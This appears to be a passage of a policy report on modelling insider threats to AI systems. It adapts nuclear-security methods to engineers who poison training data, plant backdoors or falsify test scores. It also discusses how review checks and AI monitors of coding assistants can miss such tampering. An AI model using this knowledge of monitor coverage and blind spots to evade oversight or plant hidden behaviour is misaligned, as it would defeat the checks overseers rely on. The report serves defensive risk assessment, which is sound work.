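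An engineer who tells a foreign agency how a developer filters its training data would be a passive insider, and a labeler who spoils labels would be an active, nonviolent one. Violence matters less for AI because an insider can edit a file without using force. The IAEA notes that a nonviolent insider might risk detection but probably would not risk being identified. If ten labelers share one account, their manager may find the spoiled labels and still not know who spoiled them. Separate accounts could therefore deter a labeler even if they did not help anyone find more bad labels.

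A design basis threat makes clear what the operator is responsible for, but its value depends on how well the people who write it judge which threats are credible. If they plan only for a single insider, as the experts in Bunn's survey might, a plant could meet the standard even though two employees working together could wreck it. No government is publicly known to have issued a design basis threat for companies that train military models, so the public cannot tell what kind of insider those companies are supposed to stop.

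### Vital targets and fault trees

The planners also need to know which equipment a saboteur would have to damage. They can find out with a fault tree, a diagram that starts with an unwanted event and works back through its causes. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and an OR gate joins causes that are each enough on their own.

Suppose a reactor loses its cooling only if two pumps both fail (an AND gate), and each pump fails if its motor breaks or it loses power (an OR gate). A saboteur has to disable both pumps if they have separate power supplies, but only the switchboard if they share one. Engineers call a combination of failures that is just enough to cause the unwanted event a minimal cut set. In the method Biringer and Danneels describe, the critical components and their locations become the assets to protect.

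Engineers can also use the tree to calculate how likely an accident is. If the causes are independent, engineers multiply their probabilities at an AND gate. At an OR gate, they multiply the probabilities that each cause does *not* occur and subtract the result from one. But a saboteur chooses a combination deliberately, so the list of combinations is more useful for security than the probability at the top of the tree.

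Some equipment needs protection even though losing it would not directly hurt anyone. The IAEA mentions surveillance systems and radiation monitors at exits, which an insider could disable before attacking the real target. It also suggests fixing weaknesses that are very easy to exploit, such as a monitor whose alarm level an employee can change, even if the immediate consequences seem acceptable. For an AI model, the equivalent assets include test data, access logs and backup copies of the weights.

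Planners then grade the consequences, using terms that outsiders may misread. Biringer and Danneels use a four-step scale adapted from a US military standard, on which any death makes an event "catastrophic". A facility can therefore be rated catastrophic even if it could not cause mass casualties or national breakdown, which is what the word means in this report.

Fault trees are hard to apply to AI because learned behavior can't be divided into parts that fail in known ways. Engineers know from experience how a pump's motor, seals and power supply fail, but nobody can list the combinations of weights that would make a neural network miss a truck. An analyst can draw the model as one box labeled "gives a wrong answer" and put bad data, altered weights and changed settings underneath as possible causes. This helps identify who could corrupt the model, but it doesn't show when the corrupted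 model would fail or whether a backup model would fail at the same moment.

### Path analysis

Path analysis estimates whether guards can stop an attacker in time. The *Nuclear Power Plant Security Assessment Technical Manual* (Whitehead, Potter and O'Connor, 2007) illustrates it with a saboteur who must get through a fence, an outer door, a wall and an inner door to destroy a pump. The numbers below are invented, and any alarm is assumed to sound as the attacker finishes a step.

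| Step | Chance of detection | Minutes needed | Minutes left afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | 50% | 1 | 8 |
| Outer door | 60% | 1 | 7 |
| Wall | 30% | 3 | 4 |
| Inner door | 70% | 2 | 2 |
| Pump | 100% | 2 | 0 |

Suppose the guards need six minutes to arrive. An alarm at the outer door leaves them seven, which is enough, but an alarm at the wall leaves only four. The outer door is therefore the critical detection point, the last place where detecting the attacker still allows the guards to stop him. He has a 50% chance of passing the fence unnoticed and a 40% chance of passing the outer door unnoticed, so the chance of timely detection is 1 − (0.5 × 0.4), or 80%. Detection at the pump is certain but comes too late to help. Analysts repeat the calculation for every path and judge the plant by the path with the lowest chance of timely detection.

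The guards must also win once they arrive. Whitehead and colleagues define the probability of neutralization as the number of engagements the guards win divided by the number fought. In their simplest example, one guard and one attacker fire at each other, each with a 50% chance of hitting, until at least one of them is hit. The guard wins two times in three, because the attacker also fails if both are hit. Analysts have no standard way to estimate this probability for a real plant, so they rely on expert judgment, computer simulations and mock attacks.

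Two formulas combine these estimates:

P_E = P_I × P_N

R = P_A × (1 − P_E) × C

- P_I is the probability of interruption, meaning that the guards detect the attacker and reach him in time.
- P_N is the probability of neutralization, meaning that they defeat him once they have reached him.
- P_E is the effectiveness of the whole security system, the probability that it stops an attack.
- P_A is the likelihood of an attack, here the probability of one in a given year.
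- C is the consequence of a successful attack, and R is the risk, which has the same units as C.

If P_I is 80% and P_N is 90%, P_E is 72%, so an attack has a 28% chance of succeeding. If the chance of an attack is 1% a year and a successful one would cost $1 billion, the risk is 0.01 × 0.28 × $1 billion, or $2.8 million a year.

P_A, the probability of attack, is the weakest part of the calculation. Whitehead and colleagues instead use the frequency of attacks, which they call "very difficult" to determine, and they warn against relying on past history alone. Designers usually avoid the problem by assuming that an attack occurs and calculating the resulting risk as (1 − P_E) × C. This is sensible for designing defenses such as fences, but it cannot show whether insiders or foreign states are the greater danger, since that depends partly on how often each attacks.

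Biringer and Danneels grade P_A by asking whether the adversary is present or can gain access, whether he is capable of the attack, whether he has shown any intention of carrying it out or has done something similar before, and whether he is targeting this facility. The grade rises with each yes, and they treat it as a relative estimate for ranking threats. Any organization with skilled staff must answer yes to the first two questions about insiders, and it will rarely have evidence on the others until somebody acts. The method would therefore put most workforces in the middle of the scale, whether or not they contained a saboteur.

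### Path analysis for insiders

Whitehead and colleagues mention in a footnote that an insider may start at any point along the path. For example, a maintenance worker with permission to enter the pump room passes the fence and both doors without setting off an alarm. He needs two minutes to destroy the pump, and the guards need six to arrive. P_I is therefore zero for the worker, compared with 80% for an outsider facing the same fence, doors and guards.

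Training slides from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States say that detection and delay timelines are less relevant to insiders because they can choose the best time and strategy. The IAEA says that paths and timelines may not be relevant at all, because an insider can spread actions over a long period and perform them in no predictable order.

The IAEA recommends building scenarios instead. Planners match a specific insider with a specific target, list what he would have to do and where, and identify every protective measure he would face. *Developing Vulnerable Paths and Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), part of a Sandia course on insiders, keeps more of the original method. Students choose the protection measures that most favor the adversary, estimate the time and chance of detection at each step, and allow for interruptions in the timeline, since an insider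 might disable a sensor on Monday and return on Friday.

The number of scenarios becomes unmanageable when insiders work together. An organization with 200 employees has 19,900 possible pairs, each with a different combination of access and knowledge. The IAEA suggests evaluating the measures that make collusion difficult, such as compartmentalization, which limits each person's knowledge and access to part of the work. Collusion can also involve larger groups, as in one Russian case that Camp and Williams studied, where the head of isotope production, the deputy head of finance, and several engineers, chemists and technicians pooled their expertise to steal nuclear material.

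Path analysis can be adapted to AI if its two main probabilities, P_I and P_N, get new meanings. A labeler's bad labels do nothing until a new version of the model enters service, perhaps months later. The critical detection point is therefore the last moment when the organization can withhold or withdraw that version before it does harm, and P_I is the chance that someone detects the corruption by then. P_N needs a bigger change because the IAEA considers a nonviolent insider neutralized once he has been identified, but a backdoor stays in the model even after police arrest the person who planted it. For AI, P_N should be the chance that the organization, once alerted, removes the corrupted model from service and replaces it with a sound one.

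### Attack trees and catalogs of techniques

The security specialist Bruce Schneier popularized attack trees in 1999. An attack tree has the same AND and OR gates as a fault tree, but it starts with an attacker's goal and works down to the actions that would achieve it. Analysts label each action with its cost or the skill or access it requires. They assume the attacker takes the cheapest option at an OR gate, and they add up the costs at an AND gate because he has to complete every action under it.

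In an imaginary country's power grid, a model sets the output of the power stations every few minutes. A saboteur might try to get a corrupted version of this model into service. He could either corrupt it before testing and get it through the tests, or change it after testing. The second route would be hard for an outsider, who would first have to break into the system that releases new versions. The administrator of that system already has access, so she can skip that step.

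This makes attack trees better suited to insiders than ordinary path analysis. The analyst can re-estimate how hard each attack would be for each job in the organization and see who has the easiest route. But the tree contains only the attacks the analyst thought of, and researchers are still discovering new ways to corrupt AI models. Banerjee and Aarne describe a recent experiment in which a model acquired a backdoor although neither the trigger nor the bad behavior appeared in its training data. An analyst who drew a tree before that experiment might have assumed that reading the training data carefully would prevent every attack made through that data.

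Catalogs make such gaps less likely. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a public catalog of techniques for attacking AI systems. ATLAS groups the techniques by the attacker's purpose, from scouting a target and getting access to causing damage, and illustrates them with case studies. The case studies include both real incidents and researchers' demonstrations, so a technique listed in ATLAS has not necessarily been used against a working military system. An analyst can compare a system with the catalog to find techniques that the system's defenses do not address, but the comparison does not estimate how likely each technique is.

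ATLAS is best suited to describing an outsider, who has to scout the target and break in before doing anything else. An insider can skip those stages and any alarms the defender has placed there. In 2022 a research center linked to MITRE published a separate catalog of insider techniques drawn from its members' cases. Those cases mostly involved people taking data, often by simple means and with access they already had. Neither catalog has much evidence about insiders who sabotage AI, because there are so few public cases.

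### STPA-Sec

In 2013 William Young and Nancy Leveson of MIT described STPA-Sec, a security version of a safety method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis. STPA-Sec starts with the losses an organization cannot accept and considers attackers later. For the invented grid, one such loss would be a national blackout lasting weeks.

The analysts draw the system as a set of controllers, the orders they give and the information they get back. The model orders power stations to raise or lower their output and receives meter readings, while human dispatchers watch a screen and can overrule it. For every order, the analysts then consider four ways it could be dangerous:

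- The controller does not give the order when it is needed.
- It gives the order when it would do harm.
- It gives the order too early, too late or in the wrong sequence.
- It stops too soon or continues for too long.

The final step is to work out what could cause each dangerous order. A late order to raise output might result from delayed meter readings, a corrupted model, or a dispatcher who overruled a correct order because the screen showed incorrect data.

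STPA-Sec suits learned systems because analysts can examine the effects of a wrong command without knowing which weights produced it. It can also cover insiders if the control diagram includes the people who make the model. Engineers control the model's behavior through data and training, and managers control the engineers partly on the basis of test results. A test engineer who invents a score gives the managers false information, much as a broken meter gives the model false information. An analyst who diagrams only the machines and the control room will miss this kind of sabotage.

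However, the method does not produce probabilities, and a large system can yield hundreds of dangerous scenarios with no obvious way to rank them. It also cannot show what condition would activate a backdoor. The analysts know that the model might give an order late, but not whether that would happen on an ordinary afternoon or only during the coldest week of the year.

### RAND's levels

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo and colleagues, sorts attackers into "operational capacity levels" by the resources they can devote to one operation.

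| Level | Typical operation | Approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | An amateur's attempt | One person for several days, up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | A professional looking for opportunities | One person for several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Ten experts for several months, up to $1 million |
| OC4 | A standard operation by a leading cyber power | 100 people for a year, up to $10 million |
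| OC5 | A top-priority operation by the most capable states | 1,000 people for years, up to $1 billion |

Five security levels correspond to these classes. For example, a developer at security level 3 should probably be able to stop most OC3 attempts to steal its weights. An analyst starts with the kind of attacker the developer is worried about, goes through a list of attack routes, and identifies the protections the developer would need.

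*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extends the scheme to the techniques and design knowledge behind AI models. It identifies 44 attack routes and five more security levels, which add to the protections for weights. Formal insider-threat programs start at level 3. Levels 4 and 5 involve measures such as government-standard vetting, isolated facilities and limits on researchers' travel, and some of these may require government help. The framework does not prescribe a level, and a developer might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its research techniques at level 2.

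Putting insiders at OC3 is a rough compromise. A lone labeler lacks the resources of ten experts, but he has access that ten experts might spend months trying to get. A release engineer recruited by a major state has both the access and the state's resources. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted judged routes through people, such as recruitment and weak personnel procedures, to be highly feasible for attackers at every level from OC1 to OC5. If they are right, an attacker's budget is a poor guide to whether he could succeed through an insider. But these are expert opinions about leaks and theft, and they do not cover sabotage.

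The security levels are also a limited guide to sabotage, because it differs from theft. Stealing a large model's weights means getting an enormous file out of the building, which a developer can make slow and conspicuous, while sabotage requires only a small change. A developer could score well on protecting its weights from theft and still allow one engineer to alter the training data unchecked. Banerjee and Aarne partly fill this gap with profiles of attackers who might tamper with models. They also record what each attacker stands to lose if caught, which an estimate based on resources alone leaves out.

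### A model for the invented grid

A threat model for the example grid can borrow from all these methods. The example is entirely invented and describes attacks only in enough detail to show where the defenses are.

As in STPA-Sec, the analyst starts with the consequence, here the blackout lasting weeks. The analyst then lists the assets: the records of past demand and faults, the training code, the weights, the test cases and the operating limits. The list also includes the logs and backups, because a saboteur might want to damage those first. The protective relays belong to a different department, and the model cannot change their settings.

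The analyst then goes through the jobs that give people access to these assets.

| Role | What the person can change | Possible effect | Trace left behind | Check that someone else controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data engineer | Records used for training | Model misjudges certain conditions | Edits under the engineer's account | Comparison with original meter records |
| Training engineer | Training code and weights | Worse performance or hidden behavior | Code history and saved versions | Tests by another team |
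| Test lead | Test cases, pass mark and report | A bad model passes | Differences from earlier test sets | A second team's tests |
| Release administrator | The file that enters service | An untested model runs the grid | A changed digital fingerprint | Fingerprint held by the test team |
| Control-room engineer | Operating limits | A sound model works within unsafe limits | Settings history | Comparison with approved limits |

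The list should include contractors, since two of the seven nuclear insider cases that Camp and Williams examined involved temporary contract workers. One reason to start with what people can do in their normal jobs is that seven of the ten spies in the same study obtained their secrets through ordinary duties. The other three tried to get more access, and such attempts drew attention from coworkers and investigators. In the grid example, a data engineer who asks for permission to release models likewise takes an extra step that somebody may notice.

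Next, the analyst should consider several motives for each role, because a grievance, a political cause or a blackmailer could influence any of these people. The motive may also affect the insider's legal risk. According to Banerjee and Aarne, US espionage law clearly applies to an insider working for a foreign government, but to their knowledge no court has decided whether computer-crime law covers an employee who subverts a model through legitimate access.

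The analyst can then follow one path, in which a data engineer alters some of the records before the model's annual retraining so that the new version will misjudge a rare condition. The change must get past three checks before it can affect the grid. A reviewer who examines the data catches 50% of such attempts, the test team catches 40%, and a trial in which the model makes recommendations but dispatchers still run the grid catches 30%.

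If the checks are independent, the share of attempts that all three miss is

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21, or 21%.

Suppose the data engineer is also the reviewer, or supervises the reviewer and can tell her to approve the records. The first check then catches nothing, and the share that gets through is

1 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, or 42%.

The organization chart still shows three checks, so an auditor who counted them would report 21%. That calculation includes a barrier the insider is already past, which is another form of the maintenance worker's advantage.

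The 21% figure also depends on the assumption that the three checks are independent. If the tests and the trial catch only attempts that the reviewer would have caught anyway, half of all attempts get through. If the three checks catch different kinds of tampering, they might stop every attempt. The percentages alone therefore allow any answer between zero and 50%.

The analyst also has to define what counts as detection. If the engineer alters 250 records and the reviewer has a 1% chance of noticing each one, she has a 92% chance of noticing at least one. But Biringer and Danneels count an alarm as a detection only once somebody has judged it to be genuine. If the reviewer thinks the record is a typing error, corrects it and moves on, the other 249 altered records stay in the dataset. The 50% in the example therefore has to be the chance that she becomes suspicious enough to stop the retraining.

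Catch rates measured on ordinary mistakes will also overstate how often checks catch sabotage, because a saboteur can choose changes that he expects the checks to miss. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which an AI judge failed to filter out the poisoned examples even though it had an exact description of how the attack worked and what behavior it produced. Human reviewers may do better or worse, but they will rarely have such a precise description.

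Finally, the analyst can estimate the risk. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a data engineer attempts this, and that the organization always withdraws a corrupted model it catches. P_N is then 100% and P_E is 79%. Suppose also that a corrupted model in service has a 2% chance of causing a blackout lasting weeks, because the relays and dispatchers usually prevent it. The annual chance of such a blackout is 0.01 × 0.21 × 0.02, or about one in 24,000. If the engineer controls the first check, the chance rises to about one in 12,000.

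The 1% chance of an attempt each year is a guess. If the true chance is one in ten, the answer becomes about one in 2,400, and if it is one in a thousand, about one in 240,000. The analyst therefore cannot say with any confidence how likely the blackout is. But if the percentages for the checks are roughly right, moving the data review to a department that the engineer does not control would halve the risk on this path, however often people attempt it.

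## How are insider threat models tested, and how far can they be trusted?

The risk estimate for the invented grid depends on guesses about how often engineers attempt sabotage and how often colleagues catch them. An assessor can't check those guesses by waiting to see what happens. If the true chance of a catastrophic blackout were 6% a year, a country would have roughly a one in 20 chance of getting through 50 years without one, so even that long a record wouldn't rule out a risk that high.

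Assessors rely on indirect evidence to test an insider threat model. They compare it with past cases, attack the system themselves, ask experts for estimates, simulate saboteurs, and write out the argument for safety so that others can look for its weak points.

### Past cases

The easiest test is to check whether a threat model would have identified known saboteurs. A model of Maroochy Shire that listed only the council's employees would have missed Vitek Boden, and one based on workplace grievances would have missed Rodney Wilkinson at Koeberg. Such misses show what to add to the model. Correctly identifying a known saboteur is weaker evidence, because whoever built the model had probably read about the same cases.

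Building the model from older cases and testing it on newer ones would be fairer, but Camp and Williams had only seven nuclear cases. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence for Insider Threat Mitigation* (Baweja, Barr and Murphy, 2026) also lists scarce data among the reasons insiders at nuclear sites are hard to detect.

Cybercrime has far more cases, but they are a skewed sample. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) found in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* that attackers reveal little beyond their successes. Victims can report only the attacks they notice, and some keep quiet to protect their reputations. The record also goes out of date as attackers change their methods. One well-known ransomware group used to encrypt its victims' files as well as steal them, but now increasingly just steals them.

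### Red-team exercises

A red team plays the attacker with the owner's permission. At the grid operator, a trusted engineer could use a data engineer's normal access to try to get a harmless, marked change past the data review, the tests and the trial. If she succeeds, the operator knows that an insider with that access could get past these checks.

The operator learns less when the engineer fails to get a change past its checks than when she succeeds. Checks that miss 14% of attempts would still catch her in all of 20 exercises about 5% of the time. This calculation applies only to the kinds of change she thought of trying.

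An exercise also can't show how often real employees would attempt sabotage, because the red team is acting on instructions. A real insider can wait years for a good moment, while a red team usually has weeks. Employers can't ethically let the team blackmail an employee, so coercion mostly goes untested. The result is also invalid if managers warn the defenders, as they did at Y-12.

### Expert estimates and a quantitative model

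Expert elicitation is a structured way of collecting expert judgments as numbers. In a Delphi study, experts make their estimates separately, discuss one another's figures and reasons, and then revise. The discussion can correct a misunderstanding or spread a fact that only one person knew, but it can't supply experience that nobody in the group has. Experts who have all read the same few case studies may also agree for that reason alone.

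Murray and his colleagues, many of them at the research organization SaferAI, used a Delphi study in one of the first systematic attempts to put numbers on AI-assisted cyber risk. They modeled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading states, and described the attackers with RAND's operational capacity levels. For each kind of attack, the expected loss is

annual loss = N × A × P × D

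- N is the number of attackers.
- A is the number of attempts each attacker makes in a year.
- P is the chance that an attempt succeeds.
- D is the damage, in dollars, from a successful attempt.

To estimate P, they divided each attack into steps taken from ATT&CK, MITRE's catalog of hackers' tactics. They assumed that an attack fails if any step fails, so P is the product of the chances of success at each step, given success at the step before. Errors in the estimates for each step also multiply. In a ten-step attack, a 90% chance of success at each step gives an overall chance of 35%, while 80% gives 11%.

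Murray and colleagues calculated the loss without AI, with the best AI models of October 2025, and with a hypothetical model that could solve every task in two public tests of hacking skill. They call the change in the number of attacks "volume uplift":

volume uplift = (N with AI × A with AI) ÷ (N without AI × A without AI)

Suppose 100 groups each attack 10 times a year. AI then attracts 50 more groups and lets every group attack 12 times a year. Attacks rise from 1,000 to 1,800 a year, so the volume uplift is 1.8. If AI also raises the chance of success from 5% to 6%, successful attacks rise from 50 to 108. If the damage per successful attack stays the same, the expected loss is 2.16 times as high.

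The figures for attacks without AI came from incident data, case studies and security companies' reports, and one specialist reviewed each set. For the effect of AI, the researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts to a Delphi study, and nine accepted. They covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, because it alone required about 50 estimates from each expert. For the full set of scenarios, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five invented experts. A computer then drew thousands of random values from each estimate's range and combined them to show how uncertain the total was.

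The AI of October 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest rise in phishing by amateurs. Phishing and data theft by low-level criminals had the largest increase in volume. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, and none of the four factors explained most of the increase across the scenarios.

The expected loss fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The explanation in the simulated experts' responses was that clumsy AI tools could slow skilled attackers down, which is possible. But the researchers also found that the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the original data, which by itself lowered the average. So the method probably caused part of the fall.

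In the one scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated and human experts differed more on quantities than on probabilities. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large with the human experts' estimates. One human expert apparently ignored the starting value and gave a figure with AI that was a third of the figure without it. Some human experts gave confidently narrow ranges for estimates that were far from the group's average. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They published the numbers so that experts who disagree can identify which estimate they dispute.

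None of the nine scenarios involves an insider. The researchers' selection rules would tend to exclude one, because the researchers favored attacks with many precedents and dropped combinations they considered unrealistic, such as amateurs attacking critical infrastructure. Boden was able to attack critical infrastructure with an amateur's resources because he had helped to install the system.

An assessor could adapt the formula to insiders, but its factors would behave differently. The number of people with access limits N, the number who try, so AI can raise N only by making more of them willing. A, the number of attempts each person makes, is usually small because an insider who is caught loses access. The chance of getting into the building or the network is already close to 100%, so AI can barely raise it. Expected loss in dollars is a poor measure of catastrophe, because a thousand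 small frauds and one rare disaster can have the same expected loss.

### Safety arguments

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. It is useful because reviewers can see which facts each claim depends on and dispute a particular step, but it does not produce new evidence.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's arguments about the risks from its own models. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examines Anthropic's argument that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research. METR had access to some unpublished material and concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim, though that doesn't mean the risk was high. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) was more favorable. METR found the evidence in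 that report generally clear but wanted more analysis in places.

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn that a safety case, the written argument that a system is safe, no longer proves that anyone understands the system. Companies work under time pressure, and AI can write documents that seem coherent but that no person has thought through. The researchers want the person who approves a system to show that they can explain the argument, challenge it and predict what would follow if parts of it failed. They have devised tests for this but haven't yet tried them on decision-makers.

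Barrett and colleagues also point out that somebody could attack the assurance process. A test lead who falsifies a score corrupts both the model's approval and the safety case that cites the score. The assessor therefore needs at least some evidence that can't be altered by the people under assessment.

### Means, motive and opportunity

Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, offer a template for safety cases about the models that AI companies use internally, often before release. They wrote it for IAPS to fit new rules in California, New York and the European Union. It covers harm a model causes autonomously and harm employees or contractors cause deliberately. They are most concerned about sabotage of AI research, catastrophic misuse of a model, and theft of its weights.

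The template's structure comes from criminal investigation. Harm requires means, motive and opportunity, so good evidence that any one is missing supports the case for safety. For insiders, Delaney and colleagues ask for the following.

| Factor | Question | Evidence requested |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Could an insider do serious harm and hide it? | Trials of how far the internal model helps with biological, chemical or cyber weapons, compared with public models; scores on related tests; how reliably it refuses harmful requests from staff |
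| Motive | Is anyone inclined to? | Background checks for high-risk jobs; breaches of security rules, malicious or not; how managers handle worrying behavior; how many people they flagged |
| Opportunity | Would anyone get the chance? | Numbers of people at each level of access; logs and monitoring; approval by more than one person; training against coercion; mock attacks that include help from a foreign state; past breaches |

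Delaney and colleagues expect arguments about means to weaken fastest, because models keep improving. They trust arguments about opportunity most when people regularly try to defeat the controls. They ask companies to provide evidence on all three factors, so that the case still holds if one argument fails, and to include the strongest objections to their own conclusions. If a change or an incident undermines the case, the company should update it within 14 days.

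A company only has to argue that internal use adds no meaningful risk beyond that of publicly available AI and other tools. This is a sensible test for weapons advice, since a scientist who can get the same help from a public chatbot gains little from the internal one. It suits sabotage badly, because a data engineer who corrupts a model is dangerous through her access to its training data, and comparing the company's AI with a public chatbot does not measure that access. The template does count malicious changes to a model as an insider threat, but none of the evidence requested under "means" would show whether an engineer could plant a backdoor. An assessor would have to find that out from the evidence on "opportunity".

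The number of flagged employees is also hard to interpret, because a company that barely looks for insider threats will flag very few. Delaney and colleagues treat a low number, combined with thorough vetting and strong deterrents, as evidence of safety, but the number means little unless the company also reports how many planted test cases it caught.

They recommend that companies send the insider evidence to regulators in a confidential annex, because a published list of defenses would help a saboteur. That is reasonable, but it means the public must rely on the regulator's ability to judge the evidence.

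### How AI developers treat insiders

Anthropic has published more than most developers about which insiders it does not claim to stop. Its ASL-3 security standard, which protects its more capable models, originally excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covers. In May 2025 Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state.

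Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) keeps sophisticated insiders outside the standard and says that stopping them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". It defines a "sophisticated" insider as anyone who has lasting access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access, regardless of skill, training or foreign support. A junior administrator with routine access therefore counts, as do many of the people best placed to alter a model. Some of the company's controls, such as requiring a second employee to approve access to weights, would still hinder these insiders, but Anthropic does not claim that the controls are enough.

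Anthropic (2025) limited its pilot sabotage report to harm caused largely by a model's own actions, and left out cases where deliberate human harm plays a central role. Its 2026 sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 used the same limit. An engineer who deliberately corrupts a model therefore falls outside the sabotage reports because she is human, and outside the company's security standard because she has access to the weights. Anthropic's security team runs monitoring aimed partly at malicious insiders, but the February report describes that monitoring without giving a detection rate.

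Anthropic has recommended stronger protection against insiders for the industry than it claimed for itself. Version 3 of its safety policy, which took effect in February 2026, recommends that developers protect themselves against insiders up to and including the chief executive, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" in its second risk report, citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The estimate does not cover the behavior of staff.

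The August report also revealed a large group of insiders who would not appear on an ordinary staff list. For eleven months, about 50,000 people on Anthropic's human-feedback platforms could use its models without the filters that block help with biological weapons, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers in Anthropic's threat model. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, according to the blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The disclosure is about weapons advice rather than sabotage, but developers use human feedback to train models, so people in such jobs could also try to corrupt what a model learns.

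Other developers have been less specific in public. Delaney and colleagues quote OpenAI's safety framework, which requires safeguards to withstand malicious actors "either internal or external". They also quote Google DeepMind's, which describes measures for internal use of a model that might undermine human control. Neither passage specifies which employees the company expects to be able to stop.

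### The base-rate problem

Suppose an employer has 100,000 staff, ten of whom are saboteurs. It buys a detector that flags 90% of saboteurs (its sensitivity) and 1% of innocent staff (its false-alarm rate).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saboteurs | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Innocent staff | About 1,000 | About 98,990 | 99,990 |

The detector flags about 1,009 people, and nine of them are saboteurs. The chance that a flagged person is guilty is therefore 9 ÷ 1,009, or about 0.9%. In general,

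chance of guilt = (s × b) ÷ (s × b + f × (1 − b))

where s is the sensitivity, f is the false-alarm rate and b is the base rate, the fraction of staff who are saboteurs. Here b is only 0.0001, so the innocent people dominate the result.

Better sensitivity barely helps, because a detector that caught all ten saboteurs would still be right about only 1% of the people it flagged. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% helps more, raising the figure to about 8%. For half of the flagged people to be guilty, the detector could flag only about one in 11,000 innocent people.

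A second check can do much more if its errors are independent of the first's. If the 1,009 flagged people take such a test with the same accuracy, about eight saboteurs and ten innocent people will remain flagged. But two tests that both react to late-night work or a recent divorce will mostly flag the same innocent people. Repeating one test can also increase the number of innocent people flagged. If the detector runs every month and its errors are unrelated from month to month, it will wrongly flag more than 11,000 people in a year.

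Investigating 1,009 alarms at ten hours each would keep five investigators busy for a year, and nearly all the people they investigated would have done nothing wrong. Investigators may also become less careful after clearing a hundred people in a row. Anthropic describes a similar problem among employees who approve commands from its coding assistant. Their review seems weak against harmful commands that look relevant to the task, probably because almost every command they see is harmless.

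The detector is still informative, since a flagged person is about 90 times as likely as the average employee to be a saboteur. That could justify a discreet review of the person's recent changes to training data, but not firing them.

### Detection claims based on synthetic data

Hardly any employer has ten known saboteurs on whom to test a detector. Even if one did and the detector caught nine, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%. Developers therefore often test on synthetic data, meaning invented records of employees, some of whom behave as the developer imagines a saboteur would.

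A sensitivity of 90% on such data means the detector catches 90% of the saboteurs its designers imagined. A real saboteur may behave differently, perhaps because he knows which behavior the detector flags. The false-alarm rate may also be wrong, since invented employees tend to behave more predictably than real ones, who change jobs, work through the night before a deadline and forget their passwords. If the true rate is 3% instead of 1%, the employer in the example will flag 3,000 innocent people.

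The mix of cases in the test also matters, as it did in TrojAI. If half of the synthetic employees are saboteurs, about 99% of the detector's alarms will be correct, compared with 0.9% in the workforce of 100,000.

An employer can measure false alarms without synthetic data. It can run the detector on a year of its own records and treat every alarm as false, which will be nearly right because almost everyone is innocent. To show with reasonable confidence that the false alarm rate is below one in 11,000, it would have to test about 33,000 innocent people and get no alarms. It can't measure sensitivity this way, because it doesn't know who the saboteurs are. A red team can plant test cases, but these have the same weakness as synthetic ones, since somebody on the defender's side invented them.

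Anthropic's February report gives unusually detailed figures for a comparable system, an AI monitor that checks the company's coding assistant, rather than its staff, for harmful actions. The monitor caught 91% of 187 synthetic cases, 98% of 46 and 100% of 37 from outside researchers, and all five cases that Anthropic made by editing real records. Those five are the most realistic but provide the weakest evidence, because a monitor that catches only 55% of such cases would still catch all five about one time in 20.

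In real use, the monitor flags about 10,000 items a week. A second AI model filters out common kinds of false alarm and summarizes the rest, and a researcher reads the summaries and about 20 full records. Anthropic tested the monitor but not the second model's filtering. For most employees, the monitor is guaranteed to run on only a tenth of code edits and commands, although each time it runs it also reads the earlier steps of the same task. The 91% is therefore the chance that the monitor flags an invented attack when it looks at one. Nobody has measured the chance that a person at Anthropic would find out about a real attack, which could be much lower.

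## How far does AI lower the skill an insider needs?

A threat model that describes a labeler as having no training in machine learning assumes that he can't get expert help. AI chatbots and coding agents may now give him that help. But a saboteur needs more than skill, and the table shows which of his needs AI could meet. The table is a judgment based on past cases, since nobody has measured AI's contribution to each need separately.

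| Requirement | What an insider usually has | What AI could add |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Permission to change some data, code, weights or settings | Nothing for changes the job already allows, but perhaps a way into other systems |
| Knowledge of the system | Experience of how it works and where it fails | Faster reading of manuals and code the insider can already open |
| Technical skill | A lot for an engineer, little for a labeler | Potentially a great deal |
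| Planning | Knowledge of schedules and procedures | Help with a complicated task |
| Concealment | Knowledge of who checks what | Some help, though nobody has measured how much |
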